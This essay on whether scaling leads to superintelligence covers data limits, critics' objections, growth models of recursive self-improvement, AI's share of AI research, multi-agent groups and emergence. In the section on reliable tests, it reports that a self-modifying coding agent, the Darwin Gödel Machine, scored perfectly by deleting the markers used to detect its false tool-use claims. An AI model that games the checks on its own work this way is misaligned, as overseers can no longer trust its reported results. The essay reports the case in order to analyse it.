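Developers often train models on more text per parameter than the law recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for millions of users. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

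One response is synthetic data, which is text written by models. A model can produce any amount of it, but the text includes the model's own mistakes. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare details disappeared first and the output then degenerated. Later experiments avoided this by keeping the original human text and adding synthetic text to it. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds original text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on original text alone. Training only on rephrased text didn't bring this speedup. Synthetic data can therefore make the supply of human text go much further, but these experiments, on models of up to about 3 billion parameters,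 don't show that it can replace human text.

Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that models can always write more text, so the real shortage is of independent confirmation that text is true. They suggest collecting it from commercial platforms, for example when a payment clears or a shipment arrives. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, and their paper offers formal arguments and proposed experiments rather than results. Still, the other two responses, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute, have also made the most progress where something outside the model can check its answers.

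Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check answers, but no human-written solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a base model's score on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, from 15.6% to 71.0%. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how such gains grow with computation. They found that success on mathematics problems, unlike pretraining loss, follows an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then flattens at a ceiling. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. More computation with the same method therefore eventually stops helping, and further progress needs a better method or different problems.

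Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained this way usually solved more problems than its base model on the first try, but the base model solved more when both had hundreds of tries. This suggests that the training mainly made existing abilities more reliable, although other researchers have reported new solutions after longer training.

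Using more computation during inference doesn't require new training data. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring method to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Each further gain took many times more computation. The method has since worked on much harder problems. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By 2026 AI systems had produced research-level proofs, though Genewein and colleagues call the cost of such results steep.

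A comparison from February 2025 shows how far progress had already moved away from pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then its largest model, scored 36.7% on the AIME mathematics exam, up from 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. The smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 87.3%. So the limited supply of human-written text need not stop progress, at least in mathematics and coding. It's much less clear what could check a model's answers in subjects such as history or management.

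### What critics say is missing

Several prominent researchers think that scaling up present methods will not be enough, even with these additions. They include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped create AlexNet, now says the field is "back to the age of research again".

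Sutton mainly objects that language models do not learn from what happens to them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and so has no goal by which to judge its own actions. Proponents of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. But Sutton thinks language models may also be beaten by more general methods, because they depend so heavily on human text.

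Learning after deployment, or continual learning, is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes about a passage and then train on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33% when it trained on the passage alone. But as the model trained on more passages, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

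In the meantime, developers rely on notes, databases and retraining. One round of retraining improves every copy of a model at once, which no human organisation can do with its staff. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but skills are harder to write down, and a person could read detailed notes on playing the violin and still not be able to play.

Poor data efficiency makes this problem worse. Transformer compares a teenager in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager drives 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth as far. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Waymo did not need all those miles to learn to drive, and the teenager has had sixteen years of experience with moving objects. Even so, Sutskever and many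 others think people generalise much better from limited experience.

A system that learns inefficiently can still surpass people. DeepMind's AlphaZero became much stronger at chess than any person after playing 44 million games against itself, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. It could play that many because chess games are quick and easy to simulate. No one can simulate a company or a new branch of biology as accurately. The critics' case is strongest in areas like these, where a superintelligence would have to surpass people with few examples to learn from.

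LeCun objects that language models do not understand the physical world. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which might have 100,000 entries. There are too many possible images to do the same for each one. Even at 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. LeCun explains in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* that a system that tries to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel produces a blurry average. If a ball might bounce left or right, for example, the prediction with the smallest average error is a faint ball on both sides.

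That problem affects systems that predict a single best frame. Modern video generators produce one plausible outcome, so they can show a sharp ball bouncing left. But a sharp video may still break the laws of physics. LeCun also argues that predicting so much irrelevant detail is wasteful.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are unreliable when a problem differs from those in their training data, and that they need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. A conventional program can multiply twenty-digit numbers by the same rule it uses for two-digit ones, whereas a network may have learned a method that works only for shorter numbers.

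### LeCun's comparison with a child

LeCun also argues from the amount of data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a report on a Chinese technology site, gives the details. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and each takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

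- Text: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes.
- Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes.

LeCun treats both as roughly 100 terabytes, since 30 trillion tokens would come to 90 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's numbers have changed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he used 20 megabytes a second for vision and 20 terabytes for text, which gave the child more than fifty times as much data as the model. His newer estimate for vision is more plausible. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that one human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or about 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. But with the newer numbers, the child gets only about as much data as the model.

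The number of bytes also does not measure how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes, as much data as the text of several thousand books, and learns very little. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but replies that the redundancy helps, because systems learn from regular patterns. Children who are blind from birth are a harder case for his argument, because they receive none of the visual data yet develop normal human intelligence through touch, hearing and language. So intelligence cannot require those 115 terabytes, although it may require some experience of acting in the world.

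The calculation also weakens the argument that scaling will run out of data. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports a keynote in which LeCun compared the same 100 terabytes to about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube. At that rate, YouTube receives about 17,500 times as much in a year, so any system that can learn from video would not be short of data.

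LeCun is probably right that training on text alone is not enough, at least for tasks such as controlling a robot. But this doesn't show that present methods are not enough, because developers already train the same kinds of network on images, sound and video, and use reinforcement learning to train them through practice. To reach the stronger conclusion, LeCun needs his separate argument that predicting the next piece of data fails for the physical world.

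Critics and proponents also disagree about what counts as a present method. Suppose a developer modifies a large transformer so that it keeps learning while it works, and it becomes an AGI. Sutton could say he was right about continual learning, while a proponent of scaling could say the existing approach only needed an extension. Genewein and colleagues would probably side with the proponent, because they define the current paradigm broadly. LeCun makes the bolder claim that generative prediction of the physical world has to be abandoned.

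### What the alternatives have achieved

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that learns how the world changes and what effects its own actions would have. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts a video into a compact set of numbers that describe the scene. It then predicts those numbers, rather than the pixels, for the missing or future parts of the video. For a car passing a tree, it could keep the car's position and speed and leave out the movement of each leaf.

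Meta published V-JEPA 2, a version of this design, in June 2025. It trained the system on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To plan a movement, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. It carries out the first action and then plans again. The system picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and simple.

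The evidence about physical understanding is mixed. The first V-JEPA scored 98% on an older test of telling possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On a harder version that Meta released in 2025, the leading video models scored close to chance, while people were almost perfect. LeCun says AMI's models can now spot impossible events, according to The Next Web. AMI raised $1.03 billion, but as of March 2026 LeCun had given no date for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

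Some world models depart from LeCun's design by producing images directly. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates interactive scenes that a user can move through, and these stayed consistent for a few minutes. Genie 3 makes it harder to argue that generative methods cannot model the physical world at all, but it still falls far short of what a robot would need for reliable guidance.

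Reinforcement learning without human examples has achieved superhuman results in games. Outside board games, DreamerV3, a system that DeepMind researchers and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without copying human players. It learned a world model from its own experience and practised inside that model. But games provide a clear reward and allow unlimited attempts. Nobody has shown that a system could learn language, science and practical skills from scratch in this way. Pretraining on human text is a very effective shortcut.

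Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules as Marcus recommends, have a strong record in mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. A year later, Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with a general language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which seemed to favour scaling. However, many of the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's models generated in 2026 came with Lean versions. Marcus has also argued that language models which write and run code are already partly neurosymbolic. If he is right, his idea has succeeded as an addition to large neural networks rather than a replacement for them.

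None of these programmes has yet produced a system with the breadth of a leading language model. Most of them have received far less money and computation, so this isn't strong evidence that they cannot do so. But it does mean they are no closer than scaling to being a known path to superintelligence.

### Predictions of a limit

Critics have repeatedly named limits that later models passed. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. A year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions correctly. In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and models improved greatly over the next few years. In the first version of their study, also from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, but they have since revised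 the estimate to a later date.

People not known as critics also underestimated progress. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score by any system would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla had scored 67.6% by March 2022.

LeCun's claim that text alone is not enough failed on an example he chose himself. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he expected. But clearing a table is a different task from answering a question about one, and his broader observation that no robot can do what a cat can do had not been refuted when he repeated it in February 2026. Marcus's essay also complained that neural networks were unreliable, and leading models still make confident mistakes.

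Other predictions were partly right. In December 2024 Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to supply training data. Pretraining has continued, but developers have moved much of their computation to reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Progress did not stop when one method slowed, so a limit on a single method is weak evidence of a limit on AI.

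At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, LeCun said that language models could not reason or plan, that nobody knew how to build AI agents, and that a new kind of architecture would appear within three to five years. His claim about agents has not held up, at least for software. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in less than two weeks. His forecast of a new architecture remains open until January 2030.

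## AI systems that improve AI, and large groups of AI systems

AI companies already use their own models to write code, run experiments and improve the training of later models. Better models could speed up this research, which could then produce still better models. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it is one of the routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Another is a large group of AGI systems working together. The two routes overlap because a company with one AI system that can do research could run thousands of copies of it.

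Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that helps improve itself, which would include most technologies in history. Others reserve it for AI that does all the research on its successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computation stay fixed. Replacing all of a company's researchers with AI would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if the remaining problems were harder.

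### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's 1965 argument is very short, and it is easier to assess with its unstated steps written out:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine could therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the machine itself, it could design something better than itself.
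4. Each new machine could do the same again, and the improvements would not become much smaller or slower from one machine to the next.
5. Nothing would stop this process until machines were far more intelligent than people.

Good gave roughly the first three steps and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that conclusion also depends on the last two steps.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) focuses on these growth assumptions. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that it would then improve at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such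 an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. A 1960 model of world population, for example, fitted past growth but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

This objection is strong against Bostrom's numbers, but superintelligence doesn't require them. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress. That could still lead to superintelligence fairly soon, even though it would not be an explosion in Thorstad's sense.

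Thorstad also questions the link between intelligence and the ability to design machines. David Chalmers, another philosopher, had defended Good's argument in 2010 by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers thought a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Turing also worked at the very start of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Good can avoid the first point because his machine surpasses people at every activity, including design. But that point matters for real systems, since an AI could do very well on examinations and still be poor at AI research.

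The most serious objection to the fourth premise is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but for less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and companies kept chips improving only by spending far more on research. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the researchers. Proponents reply that better AI would also supply more researchers. Whether it would supply enough depends on the quantities set out in the growth model below.

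Thorstad adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computation brought roughly linear gains. According to a post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, self-improvement produces barely more than linear growth if a machine's rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence.

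However, whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. As Ord explains, a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from chess and Go but not his evidence from weather forecasting. It also leaves open which scale matters for research.

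Thorstad cites bottlenecks and physical limits against the fifth premise. If developers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take years to build. Proponents accept that these limits exist but doubt progress would reach them soon. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human intelligence is possible with far less power than AI developers now use. This is good evidence that present hardware can improve a lot, but weaker evidence that intelligence can go far beyond the human level.

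### A simple growth model

Economists use models of research to work out whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down. The version below comes from work by Charles Jones in 1995, which Ord and Cunningham and colleagues both adapt to AI. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much intellectual work it does with a given amount of computation. Its rate of improvement is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto R^{p} A^{1-q}$$

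where $R$ is research effort. The number $p$ is the return to that effort. If $p$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice it is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The number $q$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate is divided by $2^q$ each time $A$ doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling their efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then

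$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{p-q}$$

Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by $2^p$, because there are more researchers, and divides it by $2^q$, because the ideas are harder. Growth speeds up if $p$ is greater than $q$ and slows down if $q$ is greater, even though AI is still improving itself.

With $p$ = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, the results are:

| $p/q$ | $q$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
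|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 18% less time | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same time | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 35% more time | about 53 years |

In the fastest case, the formula reaches infinity after about five and a half years. Nobody expects this to happen. This result means only that something outside the model would have to slow growth before then.

In Thorstad's semiconductor example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, an increase of about three million times, while research effort rose only about eighteenfold. In the model, $p/q$ would have to be about 5 to keep the growth rate steady under those conditions. So $p$ can be well above $q$ even when research productivity falls a great deal. Progress would have accelerated if each new generation of chips had supplied proportionately more chip designers, but it stayed steady because chips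 could not design chips by themselves.

For AI, the ratio appears to be close to the boundary. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes $p/q$ about 1. Other estimates of efficiency growth are 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale, and ten times a year when later stages of training are included. If research effort tripled in both cases, $p/q$ could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.1. The available data are therefore not enough to determine whether progress would accelerate or slow down under full automation.

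### Computation, experiments and time

The simple model leaves out several inputs that could matter more than the number of researchers. It keeps computation fixed and does not separate the computation that runs AI researchers from the computation their experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computation in 2024 for the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A thousand times as many researchers with the same number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

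This is the main weakness in the best-known case for a fast explosion. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a leading company could soon run the equivalent of 100,000 times its research staff, and that they could probably fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If only the number of researchers mattered, this would be a modest claim, because with 100,000 times the effort, a $p$ of just 0.2 would make progress ten times faster. But if a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, perhaps because it is spent waiting for experiments, progress would be at most ten times faster even with infinitely many researchers. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore depends on having very many AI researchers and on experiments taking up little of the total time.

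Economists have tried to estimate how well additional researchers can make up for a lack of computation, but the results are inconclusive. AI researchers might design smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner or get more information from each result. But many algorithmic improvements bring their full benefit only in larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, those improvements would eventually bring little further progress.

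A more complete model also includes feedback from hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, AI improves chip design, and AI and robots build more chips. The software loop would probably come first, since developers can train a new model much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. AI companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more chips. Because the simple model leaves out hardware, it can be too pessimistic over longer periods. It also leaves out experiments, which can make it too optimistic over shorter periods.

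Ord's main addition is the time between generations. Each AI system has to be built before the next round of improvement can begin, and training takes time. Suppose that AI doubles in efficiency with each generation, $p/q$ is 1.4 and the first generation takes a year. After seven doublings, the next would take only three months. If developers cannot train and test a new system faster than that, growth stops accelerating and stays at one doubling every three months. Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero. That is very unlikely if the process involves training large models, though small software improvements might take only seconds.

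The model also measures efficiency rather than intelligence. With more efficient AI, a company can run more copies of a system, but the copies may be no better at new kinds of problem. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities needed for the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at making training programs faster but remain poor at tasks such as negotiation or medical research, for which useful training data are scarce. AI research could then accelerate without producing superintelligence.

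### How much AI now contributes

The evidence comes mostly from the companies that build the systems, and each figure measures something different. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, explains that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench, a system must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later. However, CORE-Bench does not test whether a system can decide what to investigate, which is much harder than reproducing a result.

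Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This measures code rather than useful research, and AI may write more lines to do the same job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the new bottleneck. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks therefore already applies at a leading company, although Anthropic could ease this particular bottleneck by letting AI review more of the code.

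Some figures cover more than coding. Favaro and Clark compared the choices human researchers and Claude made at decision points in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it.

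That same month, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. This is compatible with the index. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed some human intervention. Such a system can save researchers a lot of time, but it does not complete the cycle Good described, in which machines design better machines.

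Independent tests of whether AI can carry out a complete research project are rare. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that engineering is no longer the hardest part of research for AI.

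Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with the tools. Those tools are now outdated, so the experiment is weak evidence about present productivity, but it does show that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

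Cunningham and colleagues combine some of these figures to estimate how strong the feedback is. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, with computation fixed, each extra point required algorithms to become about 15% more efficient. Since $p/q$ is about 1, each point must also raise research effort by about 15% for progress to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if researchers are now four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain has been only about 9% per point ($1.09^{16} \approx 4$).

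They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it applies to human work, which is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over the whole period. If productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last five points alone, the recent gain would have been about 15% per point, which is at the threshold. Small errors in the data could therefore change the conclusion. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later.

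The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' model, which he draws on, this would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since February 2025. He also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though benchmark scores have risen quickly. If he is right, the benchmarks leave out something that real research needs. However, agents may be getting further through tasks they do not finish, which would not show up in the success rate, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

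### Why self-improvement needs a reliable test

A system that changes itself needs a way to tell whether the change was an improvement. For some problems this is easy. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each version and builds on the best ones. It made an important calculation in the training of DeepMind's Gemini models 23% faster. Each result was easy to judge because a computer could check that the answer was still correct and time the calculation. The speedup reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because the calculation was a small part of the process.

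Without such a test, self-improvement tends to stall. In *Self-Refine*, a 2023 method, a language model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews this and similar work and finds that the gains usually level off after a few rounds. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models often could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. A model that misses a mistake while solving a problem may also miss it while checking the solution.

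The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025, avoids this by using an outside test. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own software, tries each new version on programming problems and keeps a collection of versions to build on. Its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and procedures. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the process also depended on problems and tests that people had written.

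A system can learn to pass even an outside test without doing what people want. In one experiment, researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' software used to detect false claims. A more capable system might find flaws in a test that its developers do not notice.

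Some advances in AI research are much easier to test than others. Developers can measure a program's speed in seconds, but they may learn the value of a new training method only after an expensive training run, since a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Judging which research questions are worth years of work takes even longer. Developers therefore lack reliable tests partly because they lack computation for experiments.

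As a deeper explanation, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system can keep improving without outside help only if it has a sufficiently complete description of itself that it can examine and modify. They base this on the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-copying machines, and prove that programs with such a description can exist. They also prove that no procedure can determine in every case whether a change is an improvement.

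These results don't rule out recursive self-improvement in practice. Human developers can't always tell in advance whether a change will help either, but they have improved AI for decades by trying things out. They have also built language models without a complete description of how such models work or of their own brains. An AI system doing research could do the same by training a separate successor and testing it. But self-improvement, like reinforcement learning, will probably be fastest where tests are easy to run and reliable. Elsewhere its speed will depend on how long real-world results take.

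### Whether many AGI systems would together be a superintelligence

Another way to go beyond human ability is to run a very large number of AGI systems. In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence: a system that thinks like a person but much faster, a large group that achieves far more than any existing group, and a single system that thinks much better than people do. A company or a scientific community already achieves things that none of its members could alone, such as designing an airliner, but no existing organisation is far better than people at nearly everything.

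Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the past decade's trends in computation continued for another ten years, then for every AI system developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people alive. They set the bar for superintelligence at about 200,000 person-years of expert work completed in about a year. A million AGI systems working at human speed would do a million person-years of work in that time, even if they stopped at night and on weekends.

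But a person-year of average work is not the same as a person-year of expert work. An AGI with the abilities of a typical human might not be able to follow a proof in advanced mathematics, and a million such systems might not produce one. Copies of an expert-level system would come much closer to the bar for superintelligence. They could also work without sleep, and new copies would not need training.

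Copies of an AI system tend to make the same mistakes, more so than varied groups of people do. Suppose 101 systems vote on a question and each is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they all make exactly the same errors. If each is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Developers can make copies more varied by giving them different instructions, information or training, but this does not help if they all share a blind spot.

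Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. Ten workers who all have to consult each other form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Human organisations reduce this burden with managers and departments, but information gets lost as it passes through them. Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM, observed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more people to talk to. AI systems need less training and can exchange messages faster, but reading those messages still uses computation, and one system's mistake can spread to the others.

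In experiments, making more attempts helps a great deal when there is a way to identify the correct ones. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had a language model try real software problems repeatedly. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and with 250 attempts it produced at least one correct solution to 56%, which automatic tests could identify. On mathematics problems without such a test, choosing the most common answer stopped helping much after about a hundred attempts, even though correct answers kept appearing among the less common ones. So making a very large number of attempts runs into the same evaluation problem as self-improvement.

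Systems that communicate have more mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several assistants did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research tasks, such as finding all the board members of a group of companies. The assistants could search for different things at once, but the group used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a related test, the number of tokens explained most of the differences in performance, so part of the gain may have come from more computation rather than cooperation.

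Later in 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues tried to separate these effects by comparing single agents and several kinds of group in 180 configurations, with similar computation budgets. On a financial task that agents could divide up, a group with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse. Groups also helped less when a single agent was already fairly good at the task.

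These experiments used small groups and models that are now old, so they cannot show what millions of AGI systems would do. Their results fit what is known about human groups. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. They held out for 62 moves but lost. Thousands of people cannot easily divide up the choice of a single chess move the way they could divide up a search through a million documents. A large group of expert-level AGI systems could therefore plausibly meet DeepMind's bar on work that can be split into parts and has checkable answers. To count as a superintelligence, it would have to do so on virtually all tasks, including those where every step depends on the one before.

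## What emergence means and whether large models show it

Scaling laws predict a model's average error, but developers have often learned what a larger model can do only after training it. Researchers say that some of these abilities "emerge". If new abilities appear without warning as models grow, the failures of today's models are weak evidence about what their successors can do. But scientists in other fields use "emergence" in an older sense, which concerns how a system is organised rather than how suddenly it improves.

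### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Most AI researchers use this definition. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it past a certain size.

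The standard example of emergence is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2020. Testers gave each model a few solved sums followed by a new one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather. A season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on one day, and a model's overall loss is likewise easier to predict than its performance on one task, because the loss is an average over a huge number of tasks.

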